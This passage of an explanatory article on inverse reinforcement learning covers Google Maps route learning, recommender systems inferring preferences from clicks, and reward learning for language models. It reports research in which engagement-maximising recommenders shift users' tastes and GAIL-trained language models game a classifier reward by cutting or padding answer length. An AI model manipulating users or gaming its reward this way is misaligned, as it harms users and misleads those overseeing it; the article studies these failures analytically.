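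### One set of scores for every destination

The system learns a reward instead of a policy because the best turn at a junction depends on the destination, which can differ with every request. A policy table would need separate entries for every destination. With 200 million segments and three exits from each, it would have 1.2 × 10¹⁷ entries, compared with 600 million for a reward table. A neural network could represent the policy more compactly, but the app would have to run it at every step of every requested route, about 100 times for an average drive.

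Once the reward is learned, only the end point changes from one request to the next. The system scores every link between segments once, stores the results, and uses a fast graph search to find the highest-scoring route between any two places. It doesn't need to imitate the randomness in drivers' choices. Under maximum-entropy IRL, the highest-scoring route is also the most probable.

Barnes and colleagues rejected the simpler design of scoring the five or so routes that Google Maps already proposes, because the route a driver actually took is often not among them. DriveIRL uses a similar design, scoring a list of candidate trajectories.

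### Receding Horizon Inverse Planning

Stored scores make the finished system fast, but training still has to solve the forward problem again after every change to the reward. In maximum-entropy IRL, the backward pass normally starts at the destination and spreads outwards one segment at a time. Barnes and colleagues instead started the pass with the value of the best route from every segment, which they computed quickly using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. This made training 16% faster without reducing accuracy.

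Loops in the road network are another difficulty, because they give the partition function infinitely many terms. Suppose every segment leads to two others and each move has a reward of −c. With each extra segment, the number of routes doubles, while the exponentiated reward of each route is multiplied by e⁻ᶜ. The sum is finite only if 2e⁻ᶜ is less than 1, so c must be greater than about 0.69. Barnes and colleagues proved a general version of this condition. In their experiments, maximum-entropy IRL tended to become unstable when rewards were close to zero, though careful settings controlled the instability.

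Their own algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), avoids the infinite sum by applying the noisy-choice model to only the next H moves. For each recorded trip, it works as follows:

1. Find the best route to the destination from every segment.
2. Starting from the values of those routes, apply the soft Bellman equation H times. This gives the probability of each move.
3. From each segment on the driver's actual route, calculate where H noisy moves followed by the best route would lead. Then repeat the calculation with the driver's own move in place of the first noisy one.
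4. Raise the reward of links that appear more often when the driver's move is used, and lower the reward of links that appear less often.

Three older methods are special cases of RHIP. With H = 0, the comparisons in step 3 cancel along the trip, leaving only the driver's route and the best route. This is maximum-margin planning, provided the reward includes the margin by which the driver's route should outscore the others. With H = 1, the driver makes one noisy choice and acts perfectly afterwards, as in Bayesian IRL. With infinite H, every choice is noisy, as in maximum-entropy IRL.

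For example, suppose a left turn leads to a single route worth −10 points. A right turn leads to a second junction, which offers two routes worth −10.5 points each. Leaving out the margin, the methods give these probabilities for the first turn:

| H | Equivalent method | Probability of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximum-margin planning | 100% |
| 1 | Bayesian IRL | 62% |
| 2 or more | Maximum-entropy IRL | 45% |

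With H = 1, only the better of the two routes on the right counts towards the value of turning right. With H = 2, both count, so turning right becomes more likely. Two noisy moves reproduce maximum-entropy IRL here because there are only two choices to make. On a real map, a larger H takes more alternatives into account but requires more computation.

In the test cities, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may plan in a similar way, considering many options nearby and only approximating the rest of the trip.

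The evidence for that explanation is weak because the gain in accuracy was tiny, and less clear than the gain in training speed. RHIP matched 50.3% of drives exactly, compared with 50.1% for the next-best method. The p-values for its lead were 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers such as scooters and mopeds. The paper calls both results statistically significant, although neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05, and argues that the test is conservative because the methods were compared on the same trips.

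### How often the routes matched

The main measure of accuracy is the share of trips for which the highest-scoring route matches the driver's route exactly, so one wrong segment out of 100 counts as a failure. A second measure, overlap, divides the number of segments the two routes share by the number that appear in either route.

The researchers compared the learned reward with two baselines. One always chose the fastest route, and the other added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

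| | Driving worldwide: exact match | Driving worldwide: overlap | Two-wheelers in test cities: exact match | Two-wheelers in test cities: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% | 45.1% | 70.5% |
| Hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% | 44.8% | 71.5% |
| RHIP | 49.6% | 72.1% | 55.6% | 75.9% |

Barnes and colleagues report relative gains of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers in exact route matches over the hand-tuned baseline. Barnes describes both gains as global, but the researchers had no worldwide data for two-wheelers. Even with the learned reward, the recommended routes failed to match about half of all drives exactly.

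Training the final worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years, the equivalent of running one graphics processor for nearly 17 months.

### Where the improvement came from

The researchers also tested different combinations of algorithm and reward model in the test cities. The simplest reward model was a weighted sum of road features, with 3,900 parameters worldwide. The second was a neural network with 144,000 parameters. The third had a separate parameter for each of the 360 million links between road segments, with a penalty that favoured leaving most parameters at zero. The fourth added the neural network's score to each link's parameter. All four started from the hand-tuned baseline, which matched 42.7% of drives in these cities.

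| Exact matches for driving | Maximum-margin planning | Bayesian IRL | Maximum-entropy IRL | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Parameter for each link | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Neural network and parameter for each link | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

Extending the neural-network reward model with a parameter for each road link raised accuracy by 3.7 to 4.6 percentage points, depending on the algorithm. Switching between Bayesian IRL, maximum-entropy IRL and RHIP, which all allow for noisy choices, had a much smaller effect, at most 0.8 points. Maximum-margin planning, which does not allow for noise, was about three points behind them in most cases, so allowing for it did help.

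The best reward here has more parameters than the road network has segments, which weakens one of the usual arguments for IRL, that a reward describes behaviour more compactly than a policy. This reward is compact only compared with a policy that covers every destination.

The link parameters are also less useful for predicting probabilities. With RHIP, the average loss, based on the negative log-probability of drivers' choices, was 26.7 for the model that used only these parameters, 3.6 for the neural network alone and 2.9 for the two combined. A reward can therefore rank the right route first more often and still greatly underestimate how likely drivers are to choose other routes.

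A parameter for one link gives no information about links elsewhere or roads that haven't been built yet. Even the more general parts of the reward did not transfer perfectly. Accuracy fell when the researchers tested regional models outside their training regions, which suggests that preferences or road conditions differ from place to place.

### Map errors inside the reward

Some of the largest link parameters correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour down a narrow street. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it. The model learned a large positive adjustment for the gated segment, which made the direct route score higher than the detour.

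In Spokane, Washington, the map had the opposite error. It showed a road as open to cars although flexible posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative adjustment there. The researchers chose their examples from the places with the largest adjustments, so these examples don't show how much of the overall improvement came from correcting such errors.

These adjustments are useful for recommending routes, but they aren't preferences. Drivers in Nottingham presumably don't prefer a road because it has a gate. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, argues that models should keep facts about which roads are available separate from what travellers want. Otherwise, correcting the map can make the reward wrong. If Google removed the private-road label in Nottingham but kept the old adjustment, the model could overrate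 the road until it was retrained.

### Whose choices the trips record

A route that matches a past trip is not necessarily the one the driver would have liked best. The driver in the earlier example hasn't heard about the bypass, so the test counts her old road as correct and the bypass as a mistake. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after careful filtering, their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users really want. Live experiments could provide better evidence, such as whether people abandon fewer of the suggested routes. They mention that the model brought improvements in live A/B experiments, which compare users given different versions of a product, but they give no figures. Outside researchers can't repeat the study because the trip data are private.

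The trips also come from people who were already navigating with the app. According to Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone*, the app starts collecting navigation data, including the route taken, shortly after the user taps Start. By then it has already recommended a route. Tran and colleagues therefore object that the platform selected the observed routes, so the routes may not reveal what the population prefers.

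The model may have partly learned how Google's existing system chose routes, because its training trips come from active navigation. Drivers did not simply follow the hand-tuned baseline, which matched fewer than half of their trips. But the study estimated travel times from historical traffic, whereas the live app also responds to current traffic, so drivers may still have followed the app's suggestions. The test trips also come from active navigation, so they can't be used to tell whether this happened.

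A later Google experiment shows that the app's advice can change where people drive. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month trial in ten US cities that aimed to reduce congestion and was not a follow-up to the IRL study. On some days, Google Maps steered drivers away from roughly 100 congested road segments in each city when a similarly fast alternative was available. This changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of observed trips, yet typical speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2%. An IRL algorithm trained only on trips from those days could infer that drivers disliked the targeted segments, even though their preferences had not changed.

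A reward learned from individual trips also leaves out the delays that drivers cause one another. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using recommendations from several navigation services. When every driver followed the recommendations, traffic used up to 14% fewer road segments than when none did. In heavy traffic, full adoption of Google Maps cut carbon dioxide emissions by about a fifth in Milan, but in Rome high adoption raised them by up to 2.2%.

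A route can suit every driver individually and still become congested when they all take it, so inferring each driver's preferences more accurately would not solve this problem. In the ten-city trial, Google dealt with congestion by adding a penalty to the busiest segments. The penalty reflected Google's goal for the road network, not a preference inferred from drivers' behaviour.

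## Content recommendation: inferring what users want from clicks

Feeds, video apps and online shops record people's choices, as Google Maps does, though clicks are harder to interpret than driving routes. A driver almost always wants to reach her destination, but someone who clicks on a video may regret it a minute later.

The user's reward is what she gets out of reading or watching something, and IRL is meant to infer it from her behaviour. The platform's reward is whatever its recommender maximises. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a typical recommender scores and ranks a pool of candidate items. The score usually predicts engagement, such as clicking, sharing or lingering, although platforms use many other signals too. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement for its ranking, such as replying to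 a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

Predictions like these come from supervised learning, not IRL. A model learns from past posts, each labelled with what the user did, and staff at the platform decide which behaviours should count. Some recommenders use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many recommendations instead of one. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual formulation, in which the recommender is the agent and the user is part of its environment. The user's clicks, purchases and ratings supply the reward, so there is no hidden reward to infer. The platform's reward matches the user's only to the extent that engagement measures what she gets out of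 the content.

### A user model built from clicks

In *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) treat the user as the agent. She sees a page of k items and clicks on one or none. Her state s summarises the items she has clicked on, and r(s, a) is her reward for option a, where not clicking is also an option. The reward depends on her history because tastes change. In the paper's example, someone who happens to hear a Taylor Swift song may come to like the singer's other songs, and may later tire of them.

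The model assumes that the user chooses each option with a probability φ(a), and that these probabilities maximise

Σ φ(a) r(s, a) + H(φ)/η,

where H is the entropy, η sets how closely she follows her reward, and the sum runs over the options on the page. This again gives the noisy-choice model, with φ(a) proportional to exp(η r(s, a)).

Training fits the reward and the choice probabilities together by solving

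min over r, max over φ of Σ [ Σ φ(a) r(sₜ, a) + H(φ)/η − r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the outer sum runs over the recorded pages and aₜ is the user's actual choice on page t. As in adversarial imitation, one side looks for choices with a high reward, and the other adjusts the reward so that the real choices outscore them. With entropy in the formula, however, the contest has an exact solution. The inner maximum is log Σ exp(η r(sₜ, a)) / η, and subtracting r(sₜ, aₜ) leaves −1/η times the log-probability of the recorded choice. Training therefore just makes the recorded clicks as probable as possible. As in DriveIRL, the partition function covers only a short list, here the options on one page.

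This is essentially McFadden's model of a single choice, with a neural network as the reward. The simulated user chooses based only on the reward from the current page. A real user might click on a cookery video partly to get more of them tomorrow, and the model would include that motive in its estimate of the user's reward for the video itself.

Chen and colleagues measured how often users chose the option that the model ranked first. The table compares the better of two versions of their model with the best conventional predictor they tried.

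| Dataset | Best conventional predictor | User model |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 66.7% | 67.4% |
| Last.fm (songs) | 21.4% | 24.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Taobao (shopping) | 35.7% | 35.9% |
| YooChoose (shopping) | 61.3% | 52.9% |
| Ant Financial (news) | 41.9% | 42.1% |

The paper describes its model as significantly better than the others, but on this measure the model was clearly ahead only on Last.fm and was far behind on YooChoose. On Yelp, replacing the entropy with a penalty on squared probabilities raised the model's accuracy from 73.0% to 76.1% on average. With this penalty, the min-max problem has no simple solution, so the adversarial training itself contributes to the result.

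### Practising on simulated users

A recommender can also learn by trial and error on the fitted model instead of on real users, who would leave if an untrained recommender showed them random items. There are about eight trillion ways to choose five items from 1,000 candidates, so Chen and colleagues fill one slot on the page at a time, with a separate value network for each slot. This takes about 5,000 evaluations per page.

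They couldn't run a live experiment, so they tested the recommenders on a second user model, fitted to 1,000 other readers of Ant Financial's news service. With five items on a page, the best conventional predictor got a click on 65% of pages. Choosing the items with the highest click probability under the new user model raised this to 71%, and reinforcement learning with the inferred reward raised it to 77%. But reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward of +1 for a click and −1 for no click reached 78%. With five items, the improvement came from planning ahead, and the inferred reward added nothing. At the other page size they tested, the inferred reward increased the share of pages with a click from 68% to 74%.

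A recommender that had not trained on the simulated users needed about 100,000 interactions to do as well as one that had. These results may not carry over to real users, because the test users came from the same kind of model as the training users, so any mistake in its assumptions would affect both.

Maximising total reward over many pages also raises an identifiability problem. Adding one point to the reward for every option on a page, including not clicking, would not change the user's behaviour, but a recommender that adds up rewards would steer her towards such pages. Treating not clicking as a reference action with a fixed reward removes the ambiguity, but it has the same drawback as for the readers of serial fiction.

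### Whose reward the other studies infer

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2020) present InvRec, which applies adversarial imitation to recommendation, in *Generative Inverse Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Recommendation*. They say it infers the reward from users' behaviour, but in their experiment it imitated another recommender, which they had trained by reinforcement learning in VirtualTB, a simulator of the Taobao shopping site. The classifier therefore learned to recognise that recommender's choices rather than what shoppers want. InvRec also kept using the simulator's own reward, adding the classifier's output as a bonus. Its click-through rate of 64.3% was higher than those of four competing methods, but the experiment doesn't show that InvRec can work without a given reward.

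In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) ask whether any reward function could explain the observed behaviour, which most IRL methods don't check. Using data on 140,000 videos and over 9 million users, they treat everyone who comments on a category of videos, such as gaming or news, as a single agent. The state is whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The action is one of six responses, each combining many or few comments with a negative, neutral or positive balance of likes and dislikes.

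The agent is "rationally inattentive": learning about a video takes effort, and the agent makes only as much effort as is worthwhile. Its behaviour fits this description if two conditions hold. First, no other action would have served it better on average, given what its choice of action reveals about its knowledge. Second, it could not have gained overall by swapping the attention it paid to different categories. Ten of the 18 categories, containing 90% of the videos, passed this test, and the others came close.

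Hoiles and colleagues then used the inferred rewards to predict responses in new data, and report an accuracy of 83%. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was at most two steps away from the observed response, on a scale where the largest possible error was five. Only 28% of the 18 predictions were exactly right. In 15 of the 18 cases, the method correctly predicted whether there would be many or few comments, but simply predicting many for popular videos and few for the rest would have been right in 16.

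The closest match to full IRL is a small study of museum visitors. *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li et al., 2017) applied maximum-entropy IRL to 4,694 visits to an archaeological museum, where people could explore digital displays on eight topics in any order. Food had the largest weight for both adults and children. Architecture had a weight of −0.71 for adults and 0.27 for children, and death had a weight of 0.13 for adults and 0.65 for children. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and did not test whether the weights predicted new visits.

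Of these four studies, only this one infers a reward from a person's series of choices while accounting for the consequences of each choice. Chen and colleagues model one page at a time, InvRec imitates a recommender, and the YouTube study analyses the combined response of many people. So far, IRL has contributed more to recommendation as a way of thinking about users than as a set of algorithms.

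### Choosing only from what is on the page

A reader can click only on articles that appear in her feed, so a click shows only that she preferred that article to the others on the page and to clicking on nothing. Museum visitors, by contrast, could look at any display, and drivers can leave the route that an app suggests.

Suppose a reader clicks one story on every page, and chooses science over celebrity news three times out of four when both are available. Her app puts celebrity news on every page but science on only one page in ten. Over 100 pages, she will click science about 7.5 times and celebrity news about 92.5 times. An analyst who assumes both were always available will conclude she prefers celebrity news by a factor of about 12. If the app acts on that conclusion, it will show her even less science, and the next batch of data will seem to confirm the analyst's mistake.

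A choice model avoids this error if the dataset records what was on each page, but many datasets don't. Chen and colleagues had to guess the options for three of their six datasets. In the film data, for instance, they assumed each user had chosen from 39 films released around the time of the rating. If a user had never heard of some of those films, the model would treat her ignorance as dislike, just as it would for the driver who doesn't know about the bypass.

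Even complete records contain no direct evidence about items that a user never saw, so a recommender that searches for the highest score can over-optimise.

### Recommendations that change tastes

Most IRL methods assume that the reward stays the same while they learn it, but recommendations can change it. A recommender that plans ahead can do better by influencing its users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. If hearing one Taylor Swift song makes the next more rewarding, a recommender that maximises total engagement may turn a user into a fan. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) notes that YouTube, Meta and others were already using reinforcement learning for recommendation, with significant improvements in performance.

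They studied the problem with simulated users, whose true preferences are known. Tastes and items are both represented as directions on a circle, and users find an item more engaging the closer its direction is to their taste. Users choose items according to the noisy-choice model, and their tastes gradually move towards what they expect the feed to provide. The researchers also made users more predictable in some parts of the circle, so that a recommender would benefit from shifting their tastes there.

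Researchers compared a recommendation policy that maximised immediate engagement with two trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. One of the latter two also received credit for recommending items that users would have liked with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Engagement, measured by | Immediate policy | Long-term policy | Long-term policy with extra credit |
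|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The plain long-term policy achieved the most engagement by shifting users toward tastes that were easy to satisfy. What users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The immediate policy also shifted tastes, though less. Rewarding the other two measures as well largely prevented the shift, but engagement was 30% lower than under the plain long-term policy, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but a company might not.

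A real platform would have to estimate users' tastes from their clicks. When the researchers did this with a neural network trained on earlier interactions, the network still ranked the long-term policies correctly. However, it badly underestimated the harm from a plain long-term policy, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. Because the researchers chose a setting in which manipulation is rewarded, the experiment shows that the incentive can arise, not how often it does in practice.

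It is also unclear which tastes should count. Someone who learns to love jazz may be glad that her feed didn't stick to her original preferences. Carroll and colleagues don't want to freeze tastes, so they also use random recommendations as a rough guide to how people would change without a recommender's influence.

### Clicking on what one doesn't want

Even with fixed tastes, people sometimes choose things they would rather not have. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to eating a bowl of crisps at a party. A host who sees the empty bowl and refills it may leave the guest worse off. Kleinberg and his colleagues show how a platform can make the same mistake even if it cares only about its users' welfare.

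Kleinberg and colleagues model a user's behaviour as controlled by two systems. System 2 is thoughtful and looks ahead, and they treat its preferences as what she really wants. System 1 reacts on impulse. Each item gives System 2 an average value of v while she is still interested, but takes time she could have spent on something else worth W to her. After each item, she remains interested with probability q. Independently, each item has a probability p of drawing System 1 straight on to the next one, which they call the content's "moreishness".

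A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. In the second, she has had enough but keeps going until an item fails to hook System 1. This takes p/(1 − p) more items on average, each of which costs her W. Her expected utility and the expected length of her visit are

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the utility would be negative, System 2 stays away altogether and both are zero.

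Take v = 2 and W = 1, and suppose the platform starts with q = 0.9 and no moreishness. It can then lengthen visits in two ways:

| Content | Length of visit | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 items | 10 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.95, p = 0) | 20 items | 20 |
| More moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.909) | 20 items | 0 |

Visits double in length in both cases, but users benefit in only one of them. In the other, they lose all the value they got from visiting. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by visit length alone. If it keeps making its content more moreish because visits are getting longer, it will eventually reach the point where users get nothing from visiting. Making the content any more moreish will then cause them to quit, even though visits had only grown longer until that point.

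Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. If raising p from 0 to 1 also raised v from 2 to 3, the user in this example would be best off with p at about 0.68, which would give her a utility of 14.7. But the platform would maximise the length of her visits by raising p to 0.95, which again reduces her utility to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues get round the general difficulty of separating goals from biases by assuming a particular bias. In their model, System 1 can prolong a visit, but System 2 decides whether to begin one. A user's return therefore suggests that she expects to benefit, which makes it more informative than the length of her visit.

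Agarwal and colleagues (2024) present what they call a System-2 recommender. According to Milli and colleagues, the method assesses whether recommendations match users' considered preferences by modeling when users return to the platform. A video that keeps someone watching but doesn't bring her back would then count for less than one that brings her back.

Returning to an app is better evidence of what users want than staying on it, but people also open apps out of habit. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues omits an important feature of addiction, that past use can change how much a person benefits from using something again or going without it. The timing of visits might help distinguish impulse from benefit if impulses fade quickly while the benefit of useful content lasts. Even so, a return reflects everything the user saw on earlier visits, so it takes a lot of data to work out which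 items prompted it.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and asked each to judge two sets of tweets. One was the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown that person, and the other was the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

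The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this: all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this: political tweets only | −0.18 |

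The ranking selected angrier and more divisive tweets than a simple list of the latest tweets, and users liked its political choices less. Internal experiments at Twitter had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the platform. This is the gap between behaviour and considered preference that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. Because the comparison used tweets from the same person's feed, people's choice to follow angry accounts can't alone explain the anger in the ranked tweets.

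The study measured reactions to individual tweets, not lasting effects on attitudes, because it did not change anyone's feed. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Guess and colleagues (2023) changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side. Such experiments may miss how a ranking influences what people post.

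### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to simulate a different feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking.

Partisanship fell mainly because the feed showed fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility fell because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore show people more of what they already believe. When the researchers broke ties in favour of non-hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without this drawback. The results could differ on real platforms, which have far more than 20 posts to choose from, perhaps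 including more civil posts from the other side.

A platform can't ask users about every post, but it can survey a small share of them, train a model to predict their answers from the content and their behaviour, and use the predictions to rank everything else. This model is the counterpart of a reward model in RLHF. An earlier method by Milli and colleagues works on a similar principle, counting passive behaviour such as lingering only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want.

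For example, suppose users want half of the posts in a survey. They linger on 60% of the posts they want and 50% of the others, and they press "like" on 20% of the posts they want and 2% of the others. Lingering raises the probability that a user wants a post only from 50% to 55%, whereas a like raises it to 91%. People linger five times as often as they press "like", so a ranking that weighted both equally would mostly reward lingering. A few thousand survey answers would be enough to correct the weights.

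These models are trained on ratings with supervised learning, so they are IRL only in the broad sense that also includes RLHF. One advantage they have over the reward models used for language models is that the person giving the rating also receives the recommendations. But Milli and colleagues report that platforms still rank mainly for engagement because they rarely observe users' stated preferences.

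Asking about individual posts also misses part of the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. A user may honestly say that she wants to see each of 20 videos and still wish she had stopped after ten. To learn this, the platform would have to ask about the whole visit, or find out whether she was glad she had visited.

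## Language models: learning from example answers

A language model's environment is much simpler than a robot's or a recommender's, which nobody can predict exactly. Each action adds a token to the text and changes nothing else. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses the prompt "What is the color of the sky?" as an example. The first state is the prompt alone, and the model's first action might be to write "The". The next state is the prompt followed by "The", and the process continues until the model picks a special token that ends the answer.

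Text generation has no predefined reward. People usually judge an answer only when it is complete, so any reward they give arrives at the last token. The discount factor then determines how strongly the model should prefer short answers. With a factor of 0.999, a good answer of 300 tokens keeps 74% of its reward, but one of 3,000 tokens keeps 5%. In their 2025 survey, Sun and van der Schaar suggest a factor of 1 for hard mathematical problems, where length doesn't matter as long as the answer is correct.

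Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no reward because it trains the model to copy the expert's answers. If each word is one token, the answer "The color of the sky is blue" gives seven training examples, each with the text so far as input and the next word as the target. IRL can use the same answers to infer a reward. The model can then be trained on that reward just by generating text, because the transitions are known: each new token is added to the text so far.

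The usual argument for using IRL on example answers is that errors compound, because an SFT model learns to continue text that experts wrote but in use has to continue its own. Foster and colleagues' analysis of behaviour cloning suggests that longer answers need not make this worse. However, Zeng and colleagues point out that the analysis assumes training finds the exact minimum of the SFT loss, which is not possible in general for a neural network. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether IRL helps in practice.

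### A penalty added to next-token prediction

In 2024 Wulfmeier and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran the study that later work often takes as its starting point. They adapted IQ-Learn, which reads both a policy and a reward off a single set of action values. A language model already produces something similar. It gives every possible next token a a score Q(s, a), called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

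log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a′).

If the logits are action values, the reward for each token is

r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′).

IQ-Learn maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, as SFT does, but adds a penalty on large rewards. With a squared penalty of strength λ, training minimises the average of

−log π(a | s) + λ ( log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′) )²

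over the tokens of the example answers. The second term is a *temporal-difference* penalty, meaning that it compares the values of successive states. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary SFT.

The penalty depends on the level of V, which SFT leaves undetermined because adding 5 to every logit changes no probabilities. With γ = 1 and a value of zero for finished answers, the penalty is zero when V equals minus the log-probability of the rest of the answer. If two tokens remain and the model gives them probabilities of 50% and 25%, V should be 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. The penalty therefore links each prediction to how predictable the later tokens are.

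### What the penalty achieved

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on summarisation, school mathematics and English-to-German translation. They used T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small version of PaLM 2. These models are small by current standards.

IQ-Learn made small improvements on all of them. In translation, PaLM 2 scored 32.3 with SFT and 34.6 with IQ-Learn on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, using the λ that did best on validation data. On T5, the gains were larger when the training set was small or the answers were long, which fits the idea that errors compound. With very few examples, SFT models got worse at summarising as training continued, while IQ-Learn models did not.

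The outputs also became more varied. Adding an entropy bonus for each token can make an SFT model's outputs more varied too, but this hurt performance much more. Varied answers could be useful in RLHF, since comparing two nearly identical answers gives little information, but the study did not test this.

The next table shows the time per training step in milliseconds. IQ-Learn can learn from the example answers alone. GAIL and an online version of IQ-Learn also have to generate new answers, and the last row shows the extra time this takes.

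| | T5 base | T5 large | T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Generating answers | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

Offline IQ-Learn took 4% to 44% longer than SFT, while the online version took three to five times as long. Online training made outputs more varied but barely improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues think this is because a language model can't delete a bad token, so online training can't teach it to return to the text an expert would have written. In a small artificial task, online training raised the success rate by over 11% when the agent could undo its mistakes, but made little difference when it couldn't.

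GAIL was much harder to train. On T5 it had to start from a model already trained with SFT, and on PaLM 2 the researchers found it too unstable to report results. One reason is that a language model controls the length of its answer. It can avoid negative rewards from the classifier by ending the answer immediately, or collect more positive rewards by writing up to the length limit, which T5 often did on the summarising task.

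Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the rewards recovered by IQ-Learn reflected the quality of new answers. They calculated rank correlations between the reward and the task's own score, where 1 means that both put the answers in the same order.

| Task | IQ-Learn reward | SFT reward |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (word overlap with a human summary) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
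| Mathematics (correct final answer) | 0.17 | −0.02 |

These figures come from the online version, whereas the main results come from the offline one. The correlation may be low in mathematics because the score depends only on the final number, so most of the tokens that earn reward don't affect it. The other two scores measure similarity to a human text, so a reward that measured only how closely an answer resembled the examples would correlate well with them.

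### A classifier as the reward

Sun and van der Schaar (2024) train a separate reward model from example answers, an approach they call *alignment from demonstrations*. They argue that comparisons are noisy and expensive to collect, and that organisations may be unable to show private data to outside raters. A hospital, for example, already has its doctors' diagnoses to use as example answers.

Their starting point is the difference between two ways to measure how far a model is from the experts. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, which penalises the model for rarely giving an answer that experts often give. The reverse KL divergence penalises it for often giving an answer that experts rarely give. Suppose experts split almost evenly between two good answers, A and B, and give a bad answer 1% of the time. Neither of these models matches them:

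| | Answer A | Answer B | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Model 2 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Model 1 is better by the forward measure, although it gives a bad answer 30% of the time. The reverse measure favours model 2, which has almost stopped giving answer B. The reverse measure may therefore be better for a chatbot when a small model can't copy everything experts do.

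Minimising it requires the probability that an expert would give each answer, which nobody knows. As in adversarial imitation, a classifier can instead estimate how much more likely an answer is to come from an expert than from the model, and the logarithm of that ratio serves as the reward. Sun and van der Schaar train the classifier once and then keep it fixed to avoid the instability of adversarial training.

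### Style or quality

The main objection to such rewards is that the classifier learns whatever separates the experts' answers from the model's, which may be style instead of quality. Suppose experts use bulleted lists in 90% of their answers and are right 80% of the time, while the model uses lists in 30% and is right 60% of the time. If format and correctness are independent, a list adds ln(0.9/0.3) − ln(0.1/0.7) = 3.0 points to the reward. Being correct adds only 1.0, so a wrong answer with a list scores about 2 points higher than a correct one without a list.

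Sun and van der Schaar raise this problem themselves. To solve it, they train the classifier to distinguish the model's answers after SFT from its answers before SFT, and leave out the experts' own texts. Both sets then come from the same model, so any quirks of the experts that SFT failed to teach can't influence the reward.

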